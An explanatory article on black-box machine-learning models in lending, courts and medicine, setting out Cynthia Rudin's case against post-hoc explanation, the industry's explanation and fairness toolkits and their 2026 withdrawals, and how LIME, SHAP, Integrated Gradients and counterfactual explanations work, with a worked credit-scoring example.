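# Do explanation tools and fairness toolkits treat the symptoms of black-box models or their opacity?

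## What is a black-box model, and what is the complaint about the industry's response?

A black-box model is a machine-learning model that people cannot follow from input to output, either because it is too complicated or because its owner keeps it secret. Hospitals, courts and lenders use such models in decisions about treatment, bail and credit. Technology companies have responded to complaints about these models mainly with two kinds of software. Explanation tools produce an account of why a finished model gave a particular output. Fairness toolkits measure how a model's results differ between groups of people and offer ways to reduce the differences.

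Some researchers think explanation tools and fairness toolkits both fail to address the problem. The best known of them, the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin, argued in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018) that organisations making serious decisions about people should give up black boxes and build models that people can understand from the start.

### A lender's model

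A lender that offers home-equity credit lines, which are loans secured on the borrower's house, wants to estimate each applicant's chance of serious late payment from the records of earlier borrowers. FICO, the American credit-scoring company, supplied one such set of records for a contest in 2018. According to *A Holistic Approach to Interpretability in Financial Lending* (Chen, Lin and colleagues, 2021), it contains about 10,000 applications from real homeowners. Each has 23 facts from credit-bureau files, called features, and one outcome, which is whether the borrower fell at least 90 days behind at any point in the 24 months after the account opened.

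A model is a formula that turns features into a prediction. Before training, the formula has a fixed shape, but its numbers (the parameters) are more or less arbitrary. A training algorithm runs the formula on the old applications, compares the outputs with what the borrowers did, and adjusts the parameters to reduce the error. It repeats this until further adjustment no longer helps, and after that the parameters don't change.

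For a new applicant with features x, the trained model returns f(x), the predicted probability of default, which is between 0 and 1. To turn that number into a decision, the lender usually picks a cut-off τ and refuses everyone with f(x) > τ (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, 2026). If τ is 0.20 and an applicant's f(x) is 0.27, the lender refuses the loan.

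Nobody has to write down a reason in this procedure. If the applicant asks for one, someone has to work it out from the formula, and how hard that is depends on the formula.

### Complexity and secrecy

Some formulas are easy to follow. Chen and colleagues used the FICO data to train one that gives an applicant risk points for each feature. One feature is an "external risk estimate", where a lower value means a riskier borrower. The formula starts from −1.094 points and adds 0.768 if the estimate is below 81, another 0.595 if below 76, another 0.748 if below 71 and another 0.782 if below 64. An applicant with an estimate of 33 is below all four thresholds and gets 1.799 points. An applicant at 78 is below only the first and gets −0.326. A loan officer can check this arithmetic by hand and see what would have to change for the points to drop.

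Now suppose the lender trains a large neural network on the same 23 features. The network multiplies the features by thousands of parameters, adds up the products, passes the sums through curved functions and feeds the results into another layer that does the same. An engineer at the lender can print out every parameter, but that won't help much, because the effect of one late payment now depends on the other 22 features in ways too complicated to state briefly. Rudin cites the old psychological finding that people can handle seven things at once, give or take two.

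Such a model is opaque because it is complex, but secrecy can make a formula of any size opaque. The standard example is COMPAS, a commercial tool that American courts use in bail and parole decisions to score how likely a person is to be arrested again after release. Its owner does not publish the formula. But experts designed COMPAS by hand, and Rudin reads its documentation as showing that people could follow the formula if they were allowed to see it.

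The social network X is an example of the reverse. The feed-ranking code it published in 2023 contained many hand-written filters, which were messy but which a patient programmer could understand. In January 2026 X published the code of a new system, in which it had replaced those manual rules with a transformer, the type of neural network behind chatbots, as the marketing news site PPC Land reported. The new system ranks posts by the engagement that the transformer predicts. X published its code both times, but outsiders could learn less from the second release about why a given post appears in a given feed.

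Publishing the code removes a model's secrecy but doesn't make it any less complex. For a trained model, the company would also have to publish the parameters, since the code alone gives only the shape of the formula. Publication might solve most of the problem with COMPAS. If the lender published its neural network, applicants and everyone else could see the formula but still couldn't follow it.

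Firms keep formulas secret largely because they sell them, and Rudin doubts that anyone has a clear way to profit from a transparent rule of a few lines. Some also defend secrecy by arguing that people would game a score if they could see its formula. Rudin replies that a score people can game was probably badly designed. For example, raising one's credit score should require becoming a better credit risk.

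### Explaining a model afterwards, or building one people can follow

Suppose the applicant with the 0.27 wants to know why. The lender can keep its neural network and produce a post-hoc explanation, an account of the model's behaviour that a separate method generates after training. The method might give each feature a number for how much it contributed to the 0.27. It might instead fit a simple model that imitates the network's outputs for similar applicants, and report what that model does.

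Or the lender can replace the network with an intrinsically interpretable model, which its designers constrain during training so that people can follow how it computes its output. The points model is an example. Among other constraints, Chen and colleagues forced its predicted risk never to fall as certain risk factors get worse. The right constraints vary a good deal by field. Using few features usually helps with a table of credit data, but Rudin, Chen and colleagues (2021) point out in *Interpretable Machine Learning* that for photographs, a model that used only a handful of pixels would make no sense to anyone.

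The distinction between transparency and post-hoc explanation is older than the complaint. Zachary Lipton's *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (2016) treated them as competing notions and questioned whether the models commonly called transparent really are.

An explanation can be judged by its faithfulness, which is how accurately it represents what the model does, and by its plausibility, which is how convincing it looks to a person. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, complained that researchers kept conflating the two, although an explanation can easily have one without the other.

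They give the example of a text generator that people train on human-written explanations. Suppose the lender trains one on thousands of refusal letters that loan officers wrote in the past, and has it draft a letter for each applicant whom the neural network puts over the cut-off. One letter gives a short credit history as the reason, which sounds right because the applicant's history is short. But suppose the network also has the applicant's sex as an input, and would have returned a risk below the cut-off for a man with the same record, while a longer history would have changed nothing. The letter is then plausible but unfaithful, because nothing in the generator's training tied its sentences to the network's calculation. Shanklin and colleagues warn that if credit law does not require notices to refused applicants to be faithful, a lender can give an innocuous reason when a protected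 characteristic was the real basis.

Jacovi and Goldberg think this combination may be the worst case, because the reader acts on the explanation. They also note that the reader would struggle to notice the problem. Anyone who could tell whether an explanation matched the model would already understand the model and wouldn't need the explanation. Researchers therefore have to test faithfulness indirectly, through what *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) calls proxies, and different proxies can give different results.

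### The complaint as an argument

Rudin put her paper online in November 2018, and *Nature Machine Intelligence* published the final version in May 2019. It is still the main statement of the case against explaining black boxes, and people on both sides tend to cite it. Rudin, who runs the Interpretable Machine Learning Lab at Duke University, had tried the alternative in public before recommending it. The 2018 FICO contest asked entrants to build a complicated black box and then explain it. Rudin's team broke the rules by submitting a model that needed no separate explanation, as We Count's *Why Are We Using Black Box Models in AI* recounts. The entry was an early version of the points model, and FICO gave it a recognition award.

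Her paper does not set the case out in numbered steps, but the wider complaint about the industry comes down to four premises and a conclusion:

1. Serious harms come from people being unable to see how a model reaches its outputs.
2. Explanation tools and fairness toolkits leave the model as hard to understand as before.
3. People cannot rely on post-hoc accounts to match the model.
4. Interpretable models of comparable accuracy are available.

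So the industry is treating symptoms, and should change the models.

Rudin relies heavily on COMPAS to illustrate the harms. A COMPAS score depends on more than 130 inputs that people type in. If 1% of entries are wrong and the errors are independent, about 73% of questionnaires (1 − 0.99^130) contain at least one error. Such errors have sometimes decided bail, and a defendant who cannot see the formula has a hard time showing that one mattered. COMPAS also does not account for the seriousness of the current charge. Judges are supposed to consider that themselves, but Rudin suspects that many don't know the score leaves it out.

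Her other cases come from outside the courts. During the 2018 California wildfires, Google displayed air-quality ratings from a company called BreezoMeter, whose secret model rated the air as ideal for outdoor activity while residents were finding ash on their cars. In medicine, a neural network for reading X-rays was found to depend on the word "portable" in the image, which identifies the type of X-ray machine, not the condition of the patient's lungs. COMPAS and BreezoMeter are black boxes mainly because they are secret, whereas the X-ray network was too complex to understand even for its developers, who had full access to it.

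The claim that the products leave the model unchanged is easiest to see with explanation tools. Boris Babic, I. Glenn Cohen and colleagues, quoted in HealthExec, say that the tool finds a readable approximation while the opaque function keeps making the decisions. Rudin also complains that engineers now have two models to debug. Chen and colleagues give an example from consumer credit. A credit agency may congratulate a customer on using little of her available credit and, in the same report, warn her that having fewer than five open accounts makes her look risky. Both messages might accurately describe one formula, but she still can't tell how it would respond if she opened more accounts.

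Rudin criticizes explanation methods, and her argument needs a small extension to cover fairness toolkits. Suppose the lender finds that its network refuses women more often than equally creditworthy men, and uses a toolkit to close the gap. The toolkit changes the network's parameters or the lender's cut-offs, but the formula is as unreadable as before. The closest Rudin comes to this point is a claim, made with colleagues, that it is much harder to find out whether a black box is biased than whether an interpretable model is.

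Most of the technical dispute is about the other two premises. Rudin argues that an explanation that matched its model everywhere would be the model itself, so any separate explanation must be wrong somewhere. She also says she has never come across a high-stakes problem that required a black box.

The argument needs all four premises. An explanation could faithfully describe why a lender's model refused one applicant and still leave the model as a whole obscure, so unreliability and continuing obscurity are separate complaints. And if the interpretable alternative were much less accurate, a lender or a hospital that accepted the other premises could reasonably keep its black box and treat the symptoms.

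Rudin's conclusion is limited to high-stakes decisions and the debugging of models, though summaries of her position often omit this. Rudin and colleagues say that advertising probably doesn't need interpretable models, and neither do tasks where a person can check the output afterwards, such as outlining the chambers of the heart on a scan. Rudin also suggests a rule that, for certain high-stakes decisions, nobody may deploy a black box when an interpretable model performs equally well. Her milder version would only require organisations that introduce a black box to report how accurate the interpretable methods were.

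### Which premises opponents reject

Much of the philosophical opposition comes from medicine. In *The Allure of Simplicity*, Grote identifies three strategies in that field: explanation tools, interpretability by design, and reliabilism, which is roughly the view that good enough test results can justify using a model that nobody understands.

Reliabilists deny that opacity causes the harm. The ethicist Alex John London is usually cited for this view. In a passage quoted in *Putting explainable AI in context*, he says that doctors' causal knowledge is often fragmentary anyway, that careful testing matters most, and that patients suffer when the demand for explanations takes priority over testing. Maya Krishnan's *Against Interpretability* (2020) goes further and disputes that there is an important black-box problem at all. Sarkar, in *Is explainable AI a race against model complexity?*,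 agrees with Rudin that explanations may never catch up with the models, but he thinks this is less of a problem than it seems, since a model can be useful even when both it and its explanation are incorrect.

Other opponents of the complaint defend the tools. *In Defense of Post Hoc Explanations of Medical AI*, in the *Hastings Center Report*, concedes that post-hoc explanations only approximate the model, but argues that they can still improve a doctor's working understanding of the system and make doctor and machine more accurate together. This contradicts the claim that the tools add nothing to users' understanding, and it considerably weakens the charge that the explanations are unfaithful to the model.

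There are two objections to the claim that good interpretable models are available. London's *Artificial Intelligence and Black‐Box Medical Decisions* (2019) maintains that the most powerful techniques often gain their accuracy by sacrificing everyone's access to what the model has learned. Some critics even call the preference for interpretable medical AI a "lethal prejudice", a charge that Hatherley, Sparrow and Howard (2022) set out to rebut in *The virtues of interpretable medical AI*. Jacovi and Goldberg instead question the word "interpretable". They argue that a designer's claim that a model is inherently interpretable still needs testing, by the same standards as any post-hoc method. Their example is attention, a component of language models that shows how heavily the model weights each word. Researchers had treated attention weights as a built-in explanation until several studies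 cast doubt on whether the weights reflected how the model reached its answer.

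## What have technology companies offered?

Between 2018 and 2021, IBM, Google, Microsoft and Amazon, which all sell cloud services for training and running models, each released software for explaining models, checking them for unfairness, or both. Most of these tools examine a trained model without changing its parameters. The fairness toolkits can also change how a model is trained, and two of the explanation packages include methods for training an interpretable model.

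### Tools that examine a finished model

Amazon added SageMaker Clarify to SageMaker, its machine-learning service, in 2020. A lender, for example, uploads a table of applications and names the outcome column and any sensitive columns, such as sex. Clarify starts a temporary copy of the trained model, runs the applications through it, and then deletes the copy. It uses the outputs to compute fairness metrics and feature attributions, which score each feature's contribution to an output.

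*New*, the blog post in which Amazon's cloud division, AWS, announced Clarify, describes an imaginary applicant called Alice whose loan is approved with a score of 87.5%. Her credit score adds 32.4 points, her employment status adds 27.2, and her income subtracts 5. The post also compares foreign and domestic workers, using a model trained on 1,000 German credit applications. The groups' shares of good outcomes differed by 21.4 percentage points in the data and by 18.8 in the model's predictions. AWS wrote that deciding whether the gap was legitimate would take further analysis, and customers who wanted to shrink it had to supply their own method.

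AWS conceded in the same post that engineers can fairly easily inspect a linear regression or tree-based model to see which features matter, but that this becomes impossible with more complex models. It offered attributions for the complex models and did not suggest going back to simpler ones, which is more or less what Rudin criticizes.

Google's Vertex Explainable AI began in 2019 as Explainable AI. Customers can request feature attributions with a prediction. These show how much each feature contributed to the difference between the prediction and a baseline value that the customer chooses. Google Cloud's *Introduction to Vertex Explainable AI* gives the example of a network that predicts how long a bike ride will take, with the median ride as the baseline. For neural networks, the service can also use gradients, which measure how much the output changes when an input changes slightly.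 Computing them requires access to the network's internals but doesn't alter the network.

The service can also return the training examples most similar to a given case. In Google's example, a model mistakes a photograph of a bird in silhouette for a plane. If the most similar training images are all planes in silhouette, the developers should collect more silhouettes of birds. If they are mainly birds, Google advises the developers to consider a more complex model, perhaps with more layers, which would make the black box harder to understand.

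Google Cloud acknowledges that an attribution for one prediction may not hold for the model as a whole, and that it doesn't always show whether a problem comes from the model or from the training data. Google's older, more manual What-If Tool (2018) lets a user edit the features of a single case, watch the output change, and compare results across groups.

Microsoft's Responsible AI dashboard combines several existing tools in one interface. Microsoft introduced it in December 2021 and made it generally available in its Azure cloud on 10 November 2022, according to *Responsible AI Dashboard and Scorecard in Azure Machine Learning* (Minsoo, 2022). The dashboard takes fairness metrics from the package Fairlearn and explanations from InterpretML. Another package, DiCE, searches for counterfactuals, the smallest changes to a case that would reverse the output. Microsoft gives the example of Taylor,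 a loan applicant who would have been approved with $10,000 more in annual income and two fewer credit cards.

For tables of data, the dashboard first trains a surrogate model to imitate the customer's model, then computes attributions for the surrogate. The attributions therefore describe the surrogate, and they apply to the customer's model only as far as the surrogate imitates it well. Microsoft calls this kind of surrogate intrinsically interpretable, which seems overstated, since the one it uses adds up many decision trees and needs an explanation method of its own.

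Minsoo demonstrates the dashboard on invented data about programmers. A model scores them from 0 to 10, and those with at least 7 get access to the language model GPT-2. The attributions show that the score depends most on whether a programmer indents code with tabs or spaces, and the counterfactuals show that a low scorer could raise their score by switching to spaces. This is useful to know, but the model is a linear regression, so an engineer could have learned much the same by reading its coefficients.

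### Tools that change training, and tools that train interpretable models

IBM's AI Fairness 360 (2018) is designed to reduce bias as well as measure it. According to LF AI, the open-source foundation that took over the project in July 2020, the toolkit has more than 70 fairness metrics and 10 algorithms for reducing bias. Some of the algorithms reweight or edit the training data, some change the training itself, and others adjust the decisions of a finished model.

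Fairlearn, which started at Microsoft Research in 2018, also measures and reduces differences between groups. Its main methods retrain a model while limiting a chosen difference. They work with almost any training algorithm, so a lender can use them and keep its neural network. In Fairlearn's *Frequently asked questions*, the maintainers say that their algorithms address only the kinds of unfairness that the supported metrics can quantify.

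Some technology companies' toolkits can train interpretable models as well as explain opaque ones. Microsoft's InterpretML, released in 2019, includes post-hoc methods but also trains explainable boosting machines, interpretable models that add up a separate learned curve for each feature. Microsoft describes a companion package, Interpret-Community, as serving both purposes. IBM's AI Explainability 360 (2019) includes algorithms that learn a short set of if-then rules, which serve as the model.

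The industry's response was never purely post-hoc, and anyone who wanted to follow Rudin's advice could do so with free software from Microsoft or IBM. Her criticism applies better to the managed products. A lender that loads a neural network into Microsoft's dashboard gets explanations of the network, but the dashboard does not train an interpretable model on the same data and compare the two. The lender would need that comparison to decide whether to keep the network.

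| Tool | Launched | Function | Effect on the model | Status in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Fairness 360 (IBM) | 2018 | Measures and reduces differences between groups | Can change the data, the training or the final decisions | Open source; latest release April 2024 |
| AI Explainability 360 (IBM) | 2019 | Explains models; trains rule-based ones | None when explaining; can train a replacement | Open source |
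| What-If Tool (Google) | 2018 | Lets users edit cases and compare groups | None; reads outputs | Open source; latest release October 2021 |
| Vertex Explainable AI (Google) | 2019, as Explainable AI | Feature attributions and similar examples | None; reads outputs and, for some methods, network internals | Deprecated 16 March; shutdown 16 March 2027 |
| Fairlearn (Microsoft) | 2018 | Measures and reduces differences between groups | Can change the training or the final decisions | Open source; latest release 8 June |
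| InterpretML (Microsoft) | 2019 | Explains models; trains interpretable ones | None when explaining; can train a replacement | Open source |
| Responsible AI dashboard (Microsoft) | December 2021 | Fairness metrics, attributions, counterfactuals | None; reads outputs | In Azure; apparently unaffected by the year's retirements |
| SageMaker Clarify (Amazon) | 2020 | Fairness metrics and feature attributions | None; reads outputs | Closed to new customers since 30 July |

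### The retreat of 2026

Google and Amazon both began to withdraw their managed explanation services in 2026. Google deprecated Vertex Explainable AI on 16 March, which means it stopped adding features, and will shut the service down on 16 March 2027. Google Cloud points customers instead to two free software libraries, SHAP and LIME. SHAP computes feature attributions, and LIME fits a simple surrogate model near a single case. Google recommends another of its own products for most of the other services on the same retirement list, but not for this one.

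In April Google turned Vertex AI, the platform that includes the service, into the Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform (Campus Technology, *Google Intros New Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform*, 2026). The new name fits the work being done there, since nearly all the entries in Google Cloud's *Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform release notes* between 9 September and 21 October concerned generative models and tools for AI agents.

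Amazon announced on 30 June that it would close Clarify to new customers a month later. Existing customers can keep using it, and Amazon will maintain its security and availability but plans no new features. AWS's *Clarify availability change* describes the fairness metrics as "standardized arithmetic", published formulas that customers can compute themselves with ordinary data-analysis libraries. Clarify uses the SHAP library internally to compute attributions, and customers can install that too.

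AWS offers sample code for putting the pieces together. Its managed evaluation service, Bedrock Evaluations, covers only foundation models, the large general-purpose models behind products such as chatbots. AWS says the service does not replace bias detection or explanation for conventional models trained on tables. A lender with a model that predicts loan defaults therefore has no managed successor.

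Clarify was one of about 20 services and features that Amazon put into maintenance together, by the count in Classmethod's *Here is a summary of AWS service terminations and maintenance mode transitions* (2026). Nine belonged to SageMaker, including tools for labelling data and analysing maps. The batch also included generative-AI products such as Amazon Q Business, a workplace assistant, so Amazon was not singling out fairness and explanation. Still, it had a newer product of its own to offer Q Business users, and nothing comparable for lenders using Clarify. Amazon had also offered Clarify at no additional cost, so it probably had little direct revenue to lose.

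These withdrawals are decent evidence that Google and Amazon no longer consider explaining conventional models a product worth developing, but they are little evidence of whether the explanations were any good. Neither company's notice mentions customers misled by an attribution. Both companies referred customers to SHAP, which rests on the same idea as much of what they were withdrawing, though their recommendation doesn't establish how well SHAP works. Neither company told customers to replace their black boxes with interpretable models, so the withdrawals don't show that either company has come to agree with Rudin.

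Microsoft retired parts of Azure Machine Learning in 2026 but seems to have kept the dashboard. The software vendor Board notes in *Azure ML* that support for version 1 of the service's development kit ended on 30 June, but Microsoft lists the dashboard as a feature of version 2, which it tells customers to move to. An automated digest of Azure notices, tokawa-ms (2025), covers a group of preview features that Microsoft scheduled for retirement on 31 March 2026, and the dashboard is not among them. When Smith (2025) asked in *AutoML "View Explanations" No Longer Showing Charts in Azure Machine Learning Studio* why his explanation charts had vanished, an external moderator on Microsoft's support forum replied that the company had removed the old tab and that he should use the dashboard.

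*Azure Machine Learning* (Berry, 2026), an independent analyst's roadmap from October, describes continuing investment in the platform underneath the dashboard, though with Microsoft Foundry as the main home for generative AI. Development of the dashboard's own code looks slow. In January 2025, RepositoryStats' *microsoft / responsible-ai-toolbox* dated its latest release to July 2024. The dashboard in Azure also accepts only tabular data and models in the format of scikit-learn, a popular Python library, which excludes much of what companies now deploy.

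The free fairness toolkits vary widely in how recently they were updated. In June 2026 the Fairlearn project compared the latest releases of six of them. Fairlearn had released a new version on 8 June, and Google had updated Fairness Indicators, which measures a model's results group by group, on 12 June. So Google was still maintaining a free fairness tool three months after deprecating its paid explanation service. The latest release of Aequitas, an auditing toolkit, was from February. AI Fairness 360 was last released in April 2024 and the What-If Tool in October 2021. A library of settled formulas may not need much updating, but users of an old release may have to fix incompatibilities with newer software themselves.

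The main practical change for the lender is that, unless it is already a Clarify customer, its own engineers will have to run the libraries, keep records for auditors, and understand the methods well enough to choose settings such as the baseline. The attributions and fairness metrics are still available for free.

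## How do post-hoc explanation tools work?

LIME and SHAP, the two libraries to which Google now refers its customers, alter an applicant's features, run the altered applications through the finished model and record how the output changes. The other two common methods, Integrated Gradients and counterfactual explanations, also test the model on altered inputs without changing the model itself. The four methods alter the inputs and summarise the results differently, so they answer different questions about the same refusal.

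A small example, adapted from one by Shanklin and colleagues, makes this easier to see. Suppose a lender's model takes four yes-or-no facts about an applicant: a short credit history (a), high utilization, meaning that she is using most of her available credit (b), a past delinquency (d), and several recent inquiries from other lenders (q). The model works in log-odds, ln(p/(1 − p)), where p is the probability of default. A log-odds of 0 is a 50% chance, and higher is riskier. Delinquency adds 3 and inquiries add 2.5. A short history and high utilization together add 4, but neither adds anything alone. With 1 for yes and 0 for no, the formula is:

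score = −7.5 + 4ab + 3d + 2.5q

An applicant with none of the four problems scores −7.5 in log-odds, a default risk of about 0.06%. An applicant with all four scores 2, a risk of about 88%. The lender refuses her because its cut-off is 20%, or −1.39 in log-odds.

Nobody needs a tool to explain a formula this short, but that makes it easy to check what each tool reports.

### LIME

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, introduced LIME, short for "local interpretable model-agnostic explanations". It builds its surrogate model in five steps:

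1. Describe the case as a row of ones and zeros that a person can read. For a text, each position can stand for a word, and for a photograph, a patch of similar pixels.
2. Make many variants of the case by switching random selections of the ones to zero, which deletes those words or greys out those patches.
3. Run every variant z through the model and keep the output f(z).
4. Give each variant a weight, π(z) = exp(−D²/σ²), where D is its distance from the original case and σ sets how quickly the weight falls with distance.
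5. Fit a linear formula g with at most K features, choosing its coefficients to minimise the sum of π(z) × (f(z) − g(z))² over all the variants.

The coefficients of g are the explanation. They define the simple formula that best imitates the model near this case.

Post-hoc explanations can help a developer see when a model is accurate for the wrong reasons. Ribeiro and colleagues trained a classifier to separate newsgroup posts about Christianity from posts about atheism, and it got 94% of unseen posts right. LIME showed that for one post the classifier relied on words such as "Posting", "Host" and "Re". "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those were in the atheism class. The high accuracy came partly from a quirk of the data, and the classifier would have done much worse on posts from elsewhere.

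The refused applicant's case shows a limit of LIME. Suppose LIME tries every combination of the four problems and weights them equally. It recovers the 3 for delinquency and the 2.5 for inquiries exactly, because those amounts don't depend on anything else in the record. For the other two features, the model adds 4 when both are present and 0 otherwise, which no linear formula can reproduce. The best linear fit, 2a + 2b − 1, gives −1 with neither problem, 1 with either one alone and 3 with both, so it is off by 1 at all four combinations, including the applicant's own.

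LIME would normally give the nearby variants more weight. If each changed feature cuts a variant's weight to a third, the coefficients on history and utilization rise from 2 to 3. As the weights fall off more steeply, the coefficients approach 4, which is how much the score would drop if she fixed just one of the two problems. The choice of σ, which controls how steeply the weights fall off, therefore partly determines the coefficients.

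Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledge that a linear formula may not be faithful to the model where the model curves sharply even close to the case. They suggest measuring how well the formula fits the variants and showing the user the result. They also warn that the readable description can be too weak to explain some predictions. For example, a list of image patches can't explain why a model labels sepia-toned photographs "retro".

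### SHAP

SHAP is based on the Shapley value, a method from cooperative game theory for dividing a team's winnings among its members. *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) treats the features as the team and the model's output as the winnings.

The Shapley value calculation starts with a reference applicant, called the baseline. It switches the features one at a time to the real applicant's values and credits each feature with the change in score at its switch. The order can affect these changes, so the calculation repeats the process for every possible order and averages each feature's credit.

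For the refused applicant, the baseline is the profile with none of the four problems. Delinquency raises the score by 3 whenever it is added, so its Shapley value is 3. Inquiries likewise get 2.5. Utilization raises the score by 4 if the short history has already been added, and by 0 if it hasn't. History comes before utilization in half of the orders, so utilization gets 2, and so does history. The four values add up to 9.5, the gap between her score and the baseline's. A lender that reports the two largest as its main reasons would name delinquency and inquiries.

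With n features, the general formula for feature i is:

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

The sum runs over every group S of the other features. The first bracket is the share of orders in which exactly the features in S come before i, and the second is the change in output when i is added to S. SHAP divides the gap between this output and the baseline output among the features.

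Lundberg and Lee proved that only one such division has three properties: the values add up to the output, a missing feature gets zero, and a feature's value never falls when the model changes so that the feature contributes more in every combination. People often cite this result as the reason to prefer SHAP. But the proof doesn't specify v(S), which should be the model's output when only the features in S are available. A trained model needs a value for every feature, so the software has to fill in the missing ones somehow.

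One option is to copy the missing values from a single baseline applicant, as in the example. Marginal (or interventional) Shapley values average over the values of many other applicants. Conditional Shapley values average only over applicants who match this one on the features in S. Sundararajan and Najmi (2019) showed in *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation* that these choices lead to very different attributions, and concluded that the uniqueness result is meaningless unless it also covers the choice of v.

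Conditional Shapley values can give credit to features that the model ignores. Sundararajan and Najmi trained a linear model on ten features of diabetes patients. The model used only three of them, but the other seven also received credit because they were correlated with those three. If a lender's network ignored sex but used something correlated with it, an auditor could wrongly conclude from such values that the network used sex directly. The marginal version avoids this, but it mixes values from different people and can produce applicants who could not exist, such as a 20-year-old with 30 years of credit history. The model's output for such an applicant may not mean much.

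Researchers don't agree on which version of the Shapley value is standard. *Computing Conditional Shapley Values Using Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) describes the conditional version as standard, but *On the Computational Tractability of the (Many) Shapley Values* (Marzouk, Bassan et al., 2025) notes that the popular SHAP algorithms typically compute the marginal one.

The choice of baseline matters just as much. Suppose the lender compares the refused applicant with a borrower who also has high utilization but none of the other problems. Utilization is the same for both, so it gets 0, and the short history gets the full 4. History has moved from joint last to first, although the model and the applicant haven't changed. Google Cloud's *Limitations of Vertex Explainable AI* warns that attributions might change significantly when users switch baselines. Setting every feature to zero is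 a common default, but according to *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions* (2022), it can give counterintuitive results because the meaning of zero is often arbitrary. Sundararajan and Najmi see an advantage in being able to choose the baseline. A baseline that matches the applicant on everything she can't change, such as her age, gives credit only to things she can change.

Exact Shapley values take a lot of computation. The FICO records have 23 features, which can be combined into 2²³ groups, or about 8.4 million. If the lender averages over 100 other applicants for each group, explaining one refusal takes more than 800 million runs of the model.

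Lundberg and Lee's shortcut, Kernel SHAP, samples some of the groups and fits a weighted linear formula to the results, much as LIME does. They chose the weights so that the coefficients equal the Shapley values when all the groups are included. A group S gets the weight (n − 1) / [C(n, |S|) × |S| × (n − |S|)], where C(n, |S|) is the number of groups of that size. The weight is infinite for the empty group and the full one, which forces the formula to match the model exactly at the baseline and at the applicant. For history and utilization, the fitted formula is 2a + 2b, which is right when neither problem or both are present but off by 2 when only one is.

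Marzouk and colleagues showed that algorithms can compute exact baseline and marginal values in a reasonable time for linear models, decision trees and tree ensembles that output a number. For neural networks, they proved that the task is NP-hard or worse, even with a single baseline. In practice, a lender with a large network has to rely on sampling, which has no formal guarantee of accuracy.

### Integrated Gradients

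Tools can also use a neural network's gradients to explain its output, but the gradient at the input being explained can be misleading. For example, a network's output might rise from 0 to 1 as its only input goes from 0 to 1, then stay flat. At an input of 2, the gradient is 0, even though the input accounts for the whole output.

Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, dealt with this by adding up gradients along the straight line from a baseline x′ to the case x. For a network F, the attribution to feature i is:

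IGᵢ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂F(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα

Every feature has its baseline value at α = 0 and its real value at α = 1. For a photograph, the baseline is usually a black image, and the points in between are dimmer copies of the photograph. Software replaces the integral with a sum over small steps, and Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 steps usually brought the result within 5% of the integral. The attributions should add up to F(x) − F(x′), so engineers can check the total and add steps if it is off.

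Like SHAP, Integrated Gradients divides the difference between the model's output and a baseline output among the input features. It moves all the features from their baseline values to their actual values together, at a steady rate, instead of switching them one by one. This needs much less computation on large inputs. For an image of 100 by 100 pixels, switching the pixels one by one in a single Shapley ordering takes 10,000 runs of the network.

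For 4ab, the method gives the same attributions as SHAP. The gradient with respect to a is 4b, which equals 4α along the line, and the integral of 4α from 0 to 1 is 2, so a gets 2. The same calculation gives 2 for b.

But this depends on how the model handles fractional values of "short history", such as 0.5, which no applicant has. If the lender's engineers had written the term as 4a²b, every real applicant would get the same score, but Integrated Gradients would attribute 2.67 to history and 1.33 to utilization. The method is therefore better suited to inputs that vary continuously, such as pixels. It also doesn't work for tree models, which have no useful gradients.

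The two methods can disagree on continuous inputs too. Sundararajan and colleagues give the example of a function that returns the smaller of two inputs. When the inputs are 1 and 3 and both baselines are 0, Integrated Gradients attributes the whole output to the input that equals 1, while the Shapley calculation attributes half to each. The researchers call a preference for either result "somewhat subjective".

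Sundararajan and colleagues also used the method to find a design fault in a network that predicts how molecules behave. Several atoms received identical attributions even though their neighbours were different. This happened because the network didn't fully combine its information about atoms with its information about pairs of atoms. But they acknowledge that their method does not address interactions between features or the logic of the network.

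### Counterfactual explanations

*Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell, 2017) proposes telling people the smallest change that would have led to a different decision. In its example, a person learns that the lender refused their loan because their income was £30,000, and that an income of £45,000 would have secured it.

To find the change, the software holds the model's parameters fixed and adjusts the input instead. It searches for the altered case x′ that minimises

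λ(f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′)

where y′ is the output the person wants and d is the distance from their real record. It raises λ until the output is close enough to the target. For d, Wachter and colleagues suggest adding up the change in each feature, divided by how much that feature typically varies between people. This tends to produce answers in which only one or two features change.

The choice of distance strongly affects which changes a counterfactual suggests. Wachter and colleagues trained a small network to predict law students' first-year marks from their earlier grades, admission test score and race. With a plain squared distance, one suggested change was to raise a grade average from 2.7 to 8.4, which no student could do. With the distance they recommend, the counterfactual for one Black student was that the predicted mark would be average if the student had scored 33.5 instead of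 28 on the test and were white. This showed that the network's output depended on race. However, a counterfactual that leaves race unchanged doesn't show that race was irrelevant, because each counterfactual reveals only some of the factors behind a decision.

When the features are yes-or-no facts, a computer can find explanations by trying combinations of changes. *Explaining Data-Driven Decisions made by AI Systems* (Fernández-Loría, Provost and Han, 2020) defines an explanation as a set of features that reverses the decision when all of them change, and that contains no smaller set that would also reverse it. The refused applicant has three such explanations. Correcting her utilization alone would get her the loan by bringing her score to −2, a risk of about 12%. A longer credit history alone would have the same effect. She could also get the loan by clearing both the delinquency and the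 inquiries. If she cleared only the delinquency, her score would be −1, a risk of about 27%, and the lender would still refuse her.

The smallest change may not be the easiest to make. A credit applicant can pay down her cards this month, but she can only wait for her credit history to get longer. Fernández-Loría and colleagues let the user rate how hard each change is to make, so that the search tries the practical ones first.

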